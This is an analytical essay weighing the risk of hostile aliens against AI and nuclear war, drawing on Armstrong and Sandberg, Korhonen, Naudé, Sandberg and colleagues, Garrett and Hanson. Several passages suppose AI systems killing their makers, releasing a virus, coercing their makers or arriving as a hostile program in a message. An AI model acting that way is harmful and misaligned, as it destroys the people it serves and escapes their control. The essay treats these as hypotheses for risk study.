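The most ambitious study of fast probes is Armstrong and Sandberg's *Eternity in six hours* (2013). They used a method called exploratory engineering, which asks what known physics allows and what future engineers could plausibly build, without predicting when. Their probe carries a replicator, a machine that can build copies of itself from the material it finds on arrival. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun, accelerates the probe, so it needs fuel only for slowing down. They considered three designs:

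| Speed | Power source for slowing down | Mass at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | nuclear fission | 35 tonnes |
| 0.8c | nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes |
| 0.99c | antimatter | 5 kilograms |

Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to start colonising every galaxy within reach. But the masses in the table assume a replicator that weighs only 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They based this weight on natural replicators such as acorns, which can grow into large structures that make more acorns. They also gave a conservative upper limit of 500 tons, taken from a 1980 design. The fission probe needs about a million kilograms at launch for each kilogram it delivers, so a 500-ton replicator would require a probe of about 500 million tons. They admitted that the fission efficiency they assumed was perhaps the least conservative part of the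 design.

A weapon wouldn't need most of this mass because it wouldn't have to slow down. The designs suggest that an old and wealthy civilisation could build fast craft. Nobody has built a replicator like the one in the study, so the study provides little evidence of what humans, or aliens at a similar stage, could do.

Breakthrough Starshot aimed to start with something much smaller. The investor Yuri Milner announced it in 2016 and pledged $100 million towards showing that it could work. In the plan described by Scientific American's *How a Billionaire's Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart*, lasers on Earth with a combined power of 100 gigawatts would push a sail about four metres wide, attached to a craft the weight of a paperclip. The craft would reach 0.2c within ten minutes and fly past Proxima Centauri about two decades later.

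The engineers found no basic flaw in this plan, but several parts are far from ready. In the laboratory, they combined tens of lasers, far fewer than the project would need, and assembled the sail material into pieces millimetres across, when the sail would need to be metres across. At about $100 per watt, the whole laser array would cost $10 trillion. Kelvin Long, one of the physicists involved, said the price would have to fall to between 1 and 5 cents per watt, and thought a launch might be 30 or 40 years away. The craft would also have to send a detectable signal home from more than four light years away.

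Most of the promised money never arrived, and the project's director, Pete Worden, told the magazine that he and his colleagues had put the programme on hold. Benford (2026), in *Starshot Is a Success Part I*, objects to calling this a failure. He says that the first phase was meant to find out whether anything made the idea impossible, that it did so, and that the programme paused in 2024 to restructure. His *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) cites Kevin Parkin's designs for sailcraft more than 100 metres across that could carry people in future centuries. Both accounts fit the same facts, which are that travel at 0.2c seems physically possible and that nobody is currently building a craft that can do it.

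A Starshot craft would make a poor weapon. One gram moving at 0.2c carries about as much energy as 440 tonnes of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's yield. The craft also couldn't stop at its destination, so it would be better suited to spying on a planet than invading it.

### Cases the argument does not cover

Aliens could have learned about Earth long before humans invented radio. Oxygen began to build up in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago, and distant astronomers could have detected it in the light that Earth reflects. The Milky Way is about 87,400 light years across, so light from Earth could reach the far side and a craft travelling at 0.1c could make the trip back in less than a million years in total. The distance argument therefore does not rule out an attack by aliens who target any planet with life.

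Turchin and Denkenberger conclude from the long survival of life on Earth that visible signs of life are not enough to trigger an attack. Wandel suggests a reason. If planets with life are common, life on Earth would not stand out, and aliens would save their probes for planets with signs of technology.

Some of those signs may be much older than radio. Sheikh and colleagues note that farming may have changed the amounts of carbon dioxide and methane in the air 6,000 to 7,000 years ago. If aliens could recognise such a change as a result of farming, the first signal would be 7,000 years old, and craft travelling at 0.1c could already be arriving from more than 600 light years away. Millions of stars lie within that distance. This is the most worrying extension of the argument, but the observers would need extraordinary skill, since scientists on Earth have far better evidence and still debate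 whether farmers caused the early changes.

Other craft may have set out without any interest in humans. Loeb points out that many stars are billions of years older than the Sun, so any civilisations there could have launched probes long ago. Even at 30 kilometres per second, a probe could cross the galaxy in less than 900 million years. Civilisations that spread from star to star regardless of who lives there could also have set out long ago. In these cases the d/c term drops out, and most of the travel time, d/v, may already have passed.

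If an alien craft is going to reach Earth at some point in a 4-billion-year period, and every century is equally likely, the chance that it arrives this century is 1 in 40 million. Turchin and Denkenberger give the same figure for an alien invasion. This estimate doesn't apply to anything that is waiting for humans to do something.

For example, a probe could already be waiting in the solar system. The arrival formula still holds, but the distance d is tiny. A probe three times as far away as the Sun would receive a radio signal from Earth in 25 minutes, and at Voyager's speed it could get here in about ten months. Astronomers can't rule out such a probe because small, silent objects are so hard to detect. Turchin and Denkenberger discuss probes that attack once a civilisation crosses some threshold. If the threshold were the use of radio, such a probe would probably have attacked by now.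 Humanity's survival is much weaker evidence against a probe with a threshold that still lies ahead, such as the creation of self-improving AI. No one has found evidence of such a probe, and its owners would have had to reach the solar system without leaving any trace that humans have noticed.

Messages are the last exception, and Turchin and Denkenberger consider a harmful message the most immediate alien risk. They describe a transmission that first attracts attention, then teaches a language through pictures and promises advanced technology. It also contains plans for a simple computer and a program to run on it, an AI that learns quickly and pursues its makers' goals. The senders need not know about humans and could have started transmitting before humans evolved. The message could come from a billion light years away and would arrive without warning.

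Distance does not prevent an attack by message, but humans could, because someone on Earth would have to detect the message, understand it, build the computer it describes and run the program. Turchin and Denkenberger think that willing helpers would be easy to find if many people could download the message, which is plausible. But astronomers have not confirmed any artificial signal from another star in more than sixty years of searching.

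### Lower probability, the same harm

Distance makes a reactive attack less likely in the near term, but no less deadly if it comes. Korhonen calculated that a one-tonne object at 0.99c would hit Earth with the energy of 130 billion tonnes of TNT. That energy depends on the object's mass and speed, so it would be nearly the same whether the object came from 10 light years away or 1,000. Turchin and Denkenberger think the radioactive particles from such an impact might kill the whole biosphere. This is doubtful for a single impact, since an asteroid ten kilometres across would typically carry about 500 times as much energy. But aliens who could launch one object at that speed could presumably launch many.

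Interstellar distances can greatly lower the rank of alien threats. If the galaxy has 10,000 civilisations that would all detect humans and try to kill everyone, and their craft travel at 0.1c, there is a 1 in 250,000 chance that one is in range. The expected death toll over the next 100 years is then at most 32,000. The tournament superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 gives an expected toll of about 30 million, nearly a thousand times as many.

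If every civilisation is hostile and has weapons that travel at or very near the speed of light, the expected toll from aliens rises to about 5 million, close to the 6 million implied by the superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear war. Under those assumptions, distance alone is not enough to rank a reactive attack below nuclear war. The case for ranking it lower also depends on how many aliens would want to attack and what they could gain.

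## Scenario studies of hostile aliens

Nobody has met an alien civilisation, so researchers have no past encounters or alien behaviour to study. They use scenario analysis instead, listing the ways contact could turn out and working out what would have to be true for each. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, tried to cover the whole range. They hoped that people who had thought through many scenarios would recognise the pattern of a real encounter, even if the details were different.

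### Beneficial, neutral and harmful contact

Contact in this study means any effect that aliens have on humanity, even if the two never meet. Humans could benefit just from learning that they are not alone, or from friendly aliens sharing their science or advice on avoiding disasters. Humans might even gain from a failed invasion by copying the invaders' technology. Contact would be neutral if the aliens stayed hidden, or if they were so dull or troublesome that finding them left people no better off.

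The harmful scenarios include accidents as well as attacks, and the attackers need not be selfish. Baum and colleagues describe "universalist" aliens who value life or happiness equally wherever it occurs. Such aliens might still destroy humanity if they could support more life with Earth's resources, or if they thought humans would one day destroy other civilisations. Rising carbon dioxide in Earth's atmosphere could alert them.

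| Route to harm | What would have to be true | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Aliens want food or slaves | They need living bodies from Earth | Machines are more useful, and life from Earth may be inedible |
| Aliens want raw materials | They expand as fast as they can | Asteroids and gas giants may be better sources |
| Aliens fear a future rival | Humans could one day threaten them | Survivors might retaliate |
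| Aliens protect other life | They see humans as destructive | Humans can't yet harm anyone outside the solar system |
| Disease | Alien organisms reach Earth | They evolved separately and may not infect life here |
| Runaway AI or probes | Their makers lost control of them | None has destroyed Earth so far |
| Harmful message | Humans receive it and act on it | Humans can refuse |

Baum and colleagues give one general reason to expect peaceful aliens. Exponential growth can't continue for long, even across a galaxy, so a civilisation that has lasted a long time has probably learned to live within its resources and doesn't need Earth's. The exception is a civilisation that spreads at the highest speed it can sustain. The argument only concerns greed, so it is no reason to worry less about universalists, disease or a runaway AI.

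The study has many more harmful scenarios than beneficial ones, but Baum and colleagues warn that this doesn't make harm more likely. Harmful scenarios may just be easier to imagine. The Guardian nevertheless ran the story under the headline "Aliens may destroy humanity to protect other civilisations, say scientists". Baum writes in *Media Page* that the coverage began after a typo correction moved the paper to the top of an online list, where a journalist noticed it.

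### Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue

Turchin and Denkenberger sort alien risks by the possible reasons nobody has seen aliens: there are none, humans haven't spotted them yet, or they are already here. They assume that superhuman AI, self-replicating nanorobots and travel near the speed of light are all possible, and that there is less than one civilisation per galaxy. On these assumptions, an invasion by a neighbour is a minuscule risk. They consider a harmful message much more dangerous. They worry most that there are no aliens at all, because this could mean civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

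They express most of this ranking in words, but they do give a few probabilities. Besides the 1 in 40 million for an invasion this century, they give a figure for a wave of self-replicating probes that starts a billion light years away and travels at half the speed of light. The wave would need 2 billion years to get here. Turchin and Denkenberger suppose that humans will be vulnerable for another 1,000 years, until they can use the full power output of the Sun. If every arrival date is equally likely, the chance that the wave comes in that period is

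1,000 ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 1 in 2 million

They give 1 in 500,000, apparently because they multiplied the distance by the speed instead of dividing. Even the corrected figure assumes a particular distance and assumes that someone launches such a wave. It doesn't account for whether the aliens are hostile, but a wave of machines that used up every planet would kill humans either way.

The catalogue also includes dangers left behind by civilisations that no longer exist, such as an abandoned AI system that still pursues its goals, or weapons that lie dormant like old landmines. Other entries don't require aliens to do anything. For example, a false belief in alien visitors could lead to bad decisions, and Turchin and Denkenberger note that even officers who work with nuclear weapons can hallucinate or believe nonsense. In one scenario, aliens keep Earth as a kind of nature reserve and might make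 humans safer by preventing some catastrophes.

### Why a first strike would be risky

Fear is the most troubling motive in the table because it doesn't require the aliens to be cruel or greedy. A cautious civilisation might destroy a younger one just because it could become dangerous later. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) compares this reasoning with that of some American planners in the Cold War, who thought that if war was bound to come and weapons kept getting more destructive, it was better to fight early. In 1954, a study group of the Joint Chiefs of Staff presented President Eisenhower with a plan to provoke a war before the Soviet Union had enough thermonuclear weapons to be a serious threat. The United States never did so. The idea faced moral and political objections, and some Soviet bombs would almost certainly have reached their targets.

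Korhonen argues that a civilisation spread across many stars would have little reason to attack humanity. It has plenty of space and materials, and it gains no security from destroying a species that can't hurt it. He is more worried about a civilisation confined to one star system, because a single fast probe could devastate its home planet and it can't verify from light years away that its neighbours are peaceful. But if it has reason to fear humans, it also has reason to fear that they would retaliate if it attacked.

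To escape revenge, the attackers would have to find every important target, hit them all hard enough, permanently destroy the victims' ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking any other civilisation. If the probabilities of these are a, b, c and d, the risk of a counter-attack is

1 − (a × b × c × d)

Attackers who were 95% sure of each would still face a risk of 18.5%. At 90%, the risk would be 34%.

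Korhonen gives several reasons why attackers would find it hard to be highly confident of success. Even if the galaxy had a million civilisations, an attack would typically come at least 400 years after the signal that prompted it, and by then the victims might have hidden colonies in space. The attackers could also misjudge the victims' strength, like a sixteenth-century captain who sees sailing boats at a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon is safe. The signals might even be bait from an advanced civilisation trying to expose aggressors.

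A few thousand survivors would be enough to restore the human population after an attack. Korhonen says that 5,000 people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would become 7 billion in little more than 700 years. At that rate it would actually take about 1,400 years, and 700 would require growth of about 2%. Either period is short for a civilisation that attacked to secure its long-term future.

The formula probably overstates the danger, because it counts every failure as a counter-attack. Survivors might be unable to retaliate or might prefer to hide. If only one failure in ten led to a counter-attack, the 18.5% would fall to less than 2%. Korhonen thinks even this risk could deter an attack. He cites a study which assumed that the ability to destroy any ten cities would deter the United States or Russia, and notes that the ten largest American cities hold about 8% of the country's people. He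 therefore suggests that a threat equivalent to 1 to 10% of a total loss may be a credible deterrent.

He concludes that interstellar wars are probably rare, because nobody could become good at them without fighting and surviving many, and an aggressor would give other civilisations a reason to join forces against it. But he admits that some aliens might consider killing inferior species a sacred duty, or might be invulnerable to retaliation.

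Deterrence also protects humans less now than it might later. Korhonen compares hostile aliens today to the United States between the end of the Second World War and the first Soviet bomb, when it could strike without fear of nuclear retaliation. If human technology keeps advancing, he thinks the aliens would have to attack this century, with forces already within about 100 light years. Turchin and Denkenberger consider this unlikely because the attackers would have to be at just the right distance and stage of development.

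Interstellar travel would make humans harder to wipe out, but also make them look more dangerous. A one-tonne craft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of the world's nuclear weapons. If humans sent a probe to a system that looked empty and it accidentally hit a planet whose inhabitants were hiding, the survivors could reasonably take it for an attack. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might give them only 12 to 24 hours' warning of a large probe. He therefore wants mission planners to be sure, beyond reasonable doubt, that the target system has no intelligent life or that the mission won't seem threatening.

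### The dark forest and the case for faster AI

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the economist Wim Naudé argues that any advanced aliens humans meet are likely to be AI systems, that these systems would have reasons to attack, and that humans should therefore speed up their own AI development. He presents the argument as a thought experiment.

Naudé expects AI on Earth to improve itself until it is superintelligent and, perhaps millions of years later, to spread through the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same will already have happened elsewhere. But it hasn't happened on Earth yet, so he is generalising from a forecast about one planet. His conclusion is still plausible because machines would survive long journeys better than animals. Even if he is right, we would still know little about what the machines would want. He mentions that AI systems, which did not evolve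 under the same pressures as humans, might prefer to cooperate with others or avoid them.

His first argument for hostility is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin in which every civilisation is like an armed hunter creeping through a dark forest. No civilisation can be sure what another intends, and a weak one can suddenly become strong, so the safest course is to stay hidden and destroy any other that appears.

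Naudé models the decision to broadcast a signal into space as a game between Earth and a civilisation near Proxima Centauri. Earth chooses whether to broadcast, and the civilisation, if it receives the signal, can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike is disastrous for Earth and benefits the attackers somewhat by removing a possible enemy. All other outcomes are worth zero to both sides. In this game, the aliens do best by striking, so Earth should stay silent.

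The conclusion follows from these payoffs, but they leave out everything that worries Korhonen. In Naudé's game, a strike always works, costs nothing and never leads to retaliation. A friendly exchange is worth nothing either, so the aliens have no reason to hold back. Suppose instead that they value their own survival at 100 and the removal of a possible enemy at 10, and that a strike carries Korhonen's 18.5% risk of losing everything. The expected value of striking is then

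(0.815 × 10) − (0.185 × 100) = −10.35

With these numbers, the aliens should leave Earth alone. Striking would be worthwhile only if they valued removing the enemy at more than about 23, so they would have to think humans were quite likely to destroy them one day. Whether they think so may depend on what they believe other civilisations think. Striking first can make sense if everyone expects to be attacked, but it rarely will if nobody does. The game therefore shows that a dark forest is possible, but not that it is the likely state of affairs.

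Naudé's other argument is that civilisations will colonise the galaxy. Any planet's resources are limited, and natural selection may favour those who expand. Even a peaceful species might want to claim nearby systems before a more aggressive one does. This argument is stronger than the dark forest because it doesn't require civilisations to fear each other. Korhonen notes that asteroids and gas giants may be more attractive than inhabited planets, which weakens the argument, but a civilisation that wanted all the available resources would still reach Earth eventually. Naudé cites an estimate that humans will meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years.

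That estimate is a serious problem for his policy advice. He says that humans may need advanced AI to detect aliens and defend themselves, so restricting AI development could be fatal. He also acknowledges that nobody has solved the problem of misaligned AI. If the encounter is equally likely at any time in the next 500 million years, waiting another century to build advanced AI would add 1 in 5 million to the chance of meeting the aliens unprepared. If haste raised the tournament superforecasters' 0.38% risk of extinction from AI by a hundredth of its value, the extra risk would be about 1 in 26,000, roughly 190 times the added risk from waiting.

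At most, the argument shows that humans should have advanced AI sometime in the next few hundred million years, which leaves plenty of time to make it safe first. Naudé also writes of moving faster towards a "post-human, AGI led civilization", so even if his plan worked, the survivors might not be human.

The dangers in Turchin and Denkenberger's catalogue that could come sooner aren't clearly reasons to develop AI faster either. Turchin and Denkenberger think a message containing a hostile AI would be most dangerous before humans have advanced AI of their own, which is a reason to develop it quickly, but humans could also protect themselves by refusing to run the program. And if a hidden probe were waiting to stop anyone who builds self-improving AI, building it sooner would bring the attack forward.

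### Hawking's warning and Loeb's reply

In 2010, the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that aliens might be an existential risk and that humans should be careful about announcing themselves. Loeb disagrees, arguing that any visitors would probably be thousands to billions of years ahead of humans and would feel no more threatened than a cyclist passing an ant colony in the pavement. If they had wanted Earth's resources, they would have come long ago. He also expects aggressive species to die young because they get hurt in conflicts, so any visitors are more likely to be peaceful and could teach humans a great deal.

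The comparison with ants answers the fear that aliens would attack in self-defence, but they could still harm us through carelessness, as a cyclist can crush ants without being afraid of them. Baum and colleagues include such accidents among their harmful scenarios. The claim that aggressive species die out early assumes that they often meet opponents who can hurt them. If civilisations are so rare that they almost never meet, an aggressive one could last as long as a peaceful one.

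Loeb was much less reassuring in an earlier Scientific American essay, *How to Tell if Extraterrestrial Visitors Are Friend or Foe*. He expected visitors to be AI systems that had come to dominate the galaxy by lasting long, copying themselves and spreading fast. None of these qualities requires kindness, and he doubted that all intelligent beings would share a moral code. He hoped that human AI systems would outsmart the alien ones, and suggested that the survivor might be whoever drew a weapon first. This view is close to the dark forest hypothesis and hard to reconcile with his later view that evolution in space favours the peaceful.

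Loeb has continued to raise the subject. He published "Security Risks from Interstellar Objects" in July 2025, and well into 2026 he wrote often about 3I/ATLAS, an object from outside the solar system, under titles such as "Is 3I/ATLAS a Friendly Gardener or a Serial Killer?" The titles show that he takes the possibility of danger seriously, but they don't show that he has changed his mind.

### Should humans send messages?

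Hawking's warning is part of a long dispute over whether to send messages to other stars. The astronomer Martin Ryle opposed sending them because he feared an attack. The geographer Jared Diamond called such plans naive and even dangerous, pointing to how humans have treated chimpanzees, gorillas and unfamiliar peoples. Some critics want a moratorium until there is an international agreement.

Supporters of sending messages reply that aliens who could attack Earth could also find it without a message, from the light it reflects or the lights of its cities at night. Korhonen adds that suspicious aliens might take a message for a trap. This is not very comforting, because aliens who suspected a trap might still attack.

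Haqq-Misra and colleagues set out the decision as a formula. In slightly simplified form, it is

value of messaging = p × (bB − hH) + M − C

Here p is the probability that aliens detect the message, b and h are the probabilities that they respond helpfully or harmfully, and B and H are the sizes of the benefit and the harm. M is other benefits, such as interesting the public in science, and C is the cost. If civilisations usually die out before a reply could reach them, the term with p disappears.

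They decline to estimate the terms that depend on aliens, because there is nothing to base the numbers on. This hardly matters for weak messages, which add so little to Earth's radio leakage that the question can be settled with M and C alone. It would matter for a powerful transmission that continued for centuries. If a harmful response would be 1,000 times as bad as a helpful one would be good, a helpful response would have to be more than 1,000 times as likely for the expected effect of contact to be positive. No observation supports or rules out such a ratio.

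It seems wise to allow weak educational messages but wait before building a powerful beacon, because one group could make the decision for everyone and nobody could take the signal back. Waiting would also have little downside in the near term, since a reply from 50 light years away would take a century to arrive, too late to help with any earlier disaster. Baum and colleagues recommend sending only simple mathematics at first. Past messages have described human DNA, which a hostile civilisation might use to design a biological weapon.

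Turchin and Denkenberger think that listening for alien signals is riskier than sending messages. A message will reach only stars within a few hundred light years before humans have AI that can defend them, whereas telescopes might pick up signals from up to 10 billion times as many stars.

### From scenarios to a probability

Comparing the risk of an alien attack with that of AI or war requires the probability that a civilisation is in range, that it notices humans, that it wants to attack, and that the attack succeeds. The scenario studies give reasons for and against each condition, but no frequencies. Historians can at least count past wars and nuclear close calls, and AI researchers can test the systems that worry them.

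Distance still sets an upper limit on the risk of a reactive attack in the next 100 years. For 10,000 civilisations with craft that travel at a tenth of the speed of light, the limit is 1 in 250,000, even if every civilisation behaved like a hunter in Liu's forest. If only one in ten wanted to attack and Korhonen's problems deterred nine out of ten of those, the risk would fall to 1 in 25 million. Both of those fractions are invented, as any others would be. The limit depends on how many civilisations exist, and the main evidence about that is that astronomers have never found one.

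## What the silence of the sky implies

In 1950, at Los Alamos, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues, "Where are they?" The Milky Way has so many stars that many civilisations should have arisen, even if the chance around each star is small. By most estimates, settling the whole galaxy would take around 10 million years, about a thousandth of its age. The Fermi paradox is the tension between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of them.

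Astronomers usually estimate how many civilisations there should be with the Drake equation:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of detectable civilisations in the Milky Way, and R is the number of stars that form each year. The next four factors are the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of those planets on which life and then intelligence develop. A fraction fc of intelligent civilisations become detectable, and they remain detectable for an average of L years. Published values of N range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

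### Why the galaxy could easily be empty

Most people who use the Drake equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this habit creates the paradox because it ignores how uncertain the factors are. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises around a star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1 and the product is 1 in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of having none is about 4 in 10^44. If a computer instead repeatedly draws each factor at random from its range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time. The average is still 100 civilisations, but in many of the draws several factors are small, which makes the product far lower than 1 in a billion.

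The real uncertainty is much wider than in the toy example, mainly because nobody knows how easily life begins. Sandberg and colleagues modelled the rate at which life arises as a distribution centred on one origin of life per habitable planet, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. With reasonable ranges for the other factors, they found a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy and a 38% chance that it is alone in the observable universe.

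The result depends heavily on that very wide range, which they chose themselves. But they also tried a method that did not use it, drawing each factor from other researchers' published estimates. This gave a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy, still far too high for an empty sky to be surprising.

They then asked how much each kind of negative evidence should change the answer. The last column below is a further calculation from their averages, giving the chance that a civilisation exists within 18 light years. From that range, attackers travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could respond to human radio signals within the next century.

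| Evidence taken into account | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Average number of civilisations | Chance of one within 18 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 27 million | at most 1 in 90 |
| No civilisation around 1,000 randomly chosen stars | 53% | 2.5 million | at most 1 in 1,000 |
| No civilisation within 59 light years | 57% | 78,000 | zero |
| No civilisation using most of a galaxy's starlight | 66% | 19 million | at most 1 in 130 |
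| No settlers have ever reached our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 0.07 | at most 1 in 35 billion |

A 52% chance that we are alone only halves the alien risk in a ranking, compared with an estimate that assumes other civilisations exist. The risk depends on the average number of civilisations, which is very large because a few combinations of factors give an extremely crowded galaxy. Before accounting for evidence from searches, the chance of a neighbour within 18 light years is thousands of times higher than the 1 in 250,000 that follows from assuming 10,000 civilisations.

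The absence of settlers makes a much bigger difference. If civilisations usually spread, a crowded galaxy would have filled up long ago, so the absence of settlers suggests that civilisations are rare and puts aliens at the bottom of the ranking. If they usually stay at home, it is only weak evidence of how many there are. The estimate of the alien threat can therefore change by a factor of hundreds of millions depending on whether civilisations usually spread, which no telescope observations have settled.

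The silence would be less reassuring if civilisations were hiding from each other, as in the dark forest hypothesis. Reiss and Feng add a physical motive for hiding, since ships travelling close to the speed of light are easy to destroy and dangerous rivals can arise quickly. But Sandberg and colleagues point out that such explanations have to apply to nearly every civilisation, since a few careless ones would break the silence. Nobody knows enough about aliens to claim that they all behave the same way.

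### The Great Filter

The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all dead matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) quotes Bostrom's description of it as a "probability barrier". According to Scientific American, the filter could lie in humanity's past, perhaps at the origin of life, or in its future.

Suppose, for illustration, that the galaxy has had 10 billion habitable planets and that none has produced a civilisation which spread. The chance of a planet getting all the way is then probably below about 1 in 10 billion:

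chance of reaching humanity's stage × chance of spreading from there < 1 in 10 billion

If the first chance is 1 in 10 billion, the second can be close to 100%. If the first is 1 in 1,000, the second has to be below 1 in 10 million, and humanity's prospects are terrible. Silence is evidence against alien neighbours, which lowers the threat from them. But unless the hard part is behind us, it is also evidence that civilisations tend to destroy themselves, for example through war or AI, which raises the threat from those causes.

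Finding life on Mars would be bad news by this reasoning. If it had begun independently of life on Earth, the origin of life could no longer be the hard step, and more of the filter would have to come later. We have already passed some of those later steps, such as the evolution of complex cells or of intelligence, so the discovery wouldn't prove that a disaster lies ahead.

*Fermi and Lotka* suggests that there may be no single filter, only many ordinary dangers. If half of all species survived each of twenty independent dangers, about one in a million would survive them all. Gamma-ray bursts, a natural cosmic threat, are the closest known thing to a single filter, but the record on Earth shows that they are rare.

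How far the silence should raise the estimates for AI and war depends partly on whether either could stop almost every civilisation, as a filter must. Alexander (2014), in *Don't fear the Filter*, argues that nuclear war probably couldn't. If 99% of 10,000 civilisations blew themselves up, 100 would be left. He thinks misaligned AI fits a little better, but finds it hard to believe that nearly every civilisation would fall victim to it.

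Sandberg and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their model. When they took the silence into account, the median estimate for the fraction of habitable planets that develop life fell by a factor of between 7 and 10^37, depending on the evidence they used. The median lifetime of a civilisation fell by at most about half. The estimate for the origin of life changed more because it was the most uncertain to begin with. They call the silence only very weak evidence that humanity will soon go extinct. That conclusion would change if biologists narrowed the uncertainty about the past steps to less than seven orders of magnitude.

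### Garrett's case for AI as the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett takes the opposite view. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024), he proposes that AI destroys most civilisations before they can live on more than one planet. AI can improve quickly because it depends mostly on computing, while settling other planets requires a lot of energy and material and may take centuries. In the meantime, the whole civilisation is in one place. Competing groups might give AI systems control of weapons and unintentionally start a nuclear war, or a superintelligent system might decide that its makers use too many resources and release a deadly virus. Garrett recommends strict regulation of AI and faster progress towards settling other planets.

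Garrett estimates that civilisations would then remain detectable for only 100 to 200 years. He takes 0.1 for the product of the first three factors in the Drake equation and an optimistic 0.1 for the product of the next three, so that

N = 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 × L

With L between 100 and 200, only one or two civilisations exist in the galaxy at any time, which is consistent with the failure to detect any.

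The silence is also consistent with much longer lifetimes, so consistency is a weak test. If civilisations lasted a million years, the same equation would give 10,000 of them, or one for every 25 million stars. One radio survey that Garrett cites covered 1,327 nearby stars. The chance that any of them would have a civilisation is about 1 in 19,000, so the survey would almost certainly have found nothing whether lifetimes were short or that long. Garrett also notes that biologists often suggest values many orders of magnitude below 0.1 for the factors that involve life. If one of these factors were 1 in a million instead, civilisations could last 10 million years and there would still be only one at a time.

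His argument for a short lifetime therefore depends on what he expects AI to do on Earth, and the silence adds almost nothing to it. Someone who agrees with him about AI has reason to worry, and would have just as much reason if we couldn't observe the sky at all.

### Would a destructive AI be visible?

A superintelligent AI that replaced its makers would still be there afterwards. Garrett himself writes that a machine civilisation would be especially well suited to spreading through the galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) points out that searches should then be able to find the machines. An AI system that kills its makers and keeps growing replaces one civilisation with a more visible one, so it can't explain why the sky is empty.

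*Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, an online forum post, treats this objection as a reason for optimism. If AI often consumed planets for its own purposes, astronomers should see stars suddenly dim, brighten or disappear. They don't, so the author concludes that something must stop the growth of technology before AI gets that far.

A commenter replied that the same reasoning would count equally against civilisations that kept control of their AI. Some of those would also have spread, and nobody has seen them either. Silence lowers the probability of both outcomes by about the same amount, so it gives almost no evidence about which is more likely once a civilisation builds AI. The simplest conclusion is that few or no civilisations nearby have reached that point. The logic seems right to me, and it defeats both Garrett's pessimism and the post's optimism.

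Others have suggested that AI might kill its makers and then stay quiet. Martin Rees and Mario Livio proposed in 2024 that AI systems might have no urge to expand because they did not evolve by natural selection. *Rare AI and the Fermi Paradox*, another forum post, answers that an AI aggressive enough to kill its creators would probably have some interest in expanding. *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* describes the filter as one that removes large, visible civilisations. This need not mean extinction, since a powerful AI could also persuade or force its makers to stay small. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might spread by sending out small probes and archives that nobody would notice from a distance.

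Searches have also covered very little of the sky. Another commenter under *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* notes that the best catalogue of individual stars covers about 1% of the Milky Way. Astronomers have checked only tens of thousands of candidates for the excess heat of a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical structure around a star that collects its light.

The objection is much weaker against Garrett's other route, in which AI systems escalate a conflict into nuclear war. Such a war could destroy the machines as well as their makers, leaving nothing to spread. If the silence is evidence for any kind of AI disaster, it supports this one over a takeover, though Alexander's point about reliability still applies.

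### When would humanity meet an expanding civilisation?

Hanson later modelled the civilisations that do spread. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) calls aliens loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and quiet otherwise.

The model starts from a puzzle about timing. Suppose that advanced life requires n hard steps, each of which usually takes much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them within a time T is then proportional to

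T^n

If advanced life requires six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce it. Some small stars will shine for trillions of years, so nearly all advanced life should appear far in the future. Hanson and colleagues calculate that more than 99% of it would appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

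Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early arrival by proposing a deadline. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, a species like ours can appear only before they do. Alternatively, planets around small, long-lived stars may be unsuitable for advanced life, in which case humans are not especially early and the main reason for the model disappears. Hanson and colleagues reply that this assumes life must follow a path much like Earth's.

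The model has only three unknowns, and each can be estimated from observation. The first is the number of hard steps, which on average should divide a planet's habitable period into equal parts. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and about 1.1 billion years remain of a total 5.4 billion. The first interval implies about 12 steps and the second about 4, and the model uses 6 as a cautious middle value. The second unknown is how often loud civilisations arise, which can be estimated by treating the present as a typical date for one to begin.

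The model's last parameter is the speed of expansion. A species that expanded slowly would be visible across a large area of the sky long before it arrived, and nobody has seen one. If expanding species move faster than about half the speed of light, they have already taken most of the places from which they could be seen, so a species that still has its planet would probably see nothing. On this model, aliens could be on their way even though the sky looks empty.

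| | Half the speed of light, 6 steps | Three quarters of the speed of light, 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of meeting by | 19 million years from now | 6 million years |
| 25% chance by | 488 million years | 188 million years |
| 75% chance by | 2.2 billion years | 882 million years |

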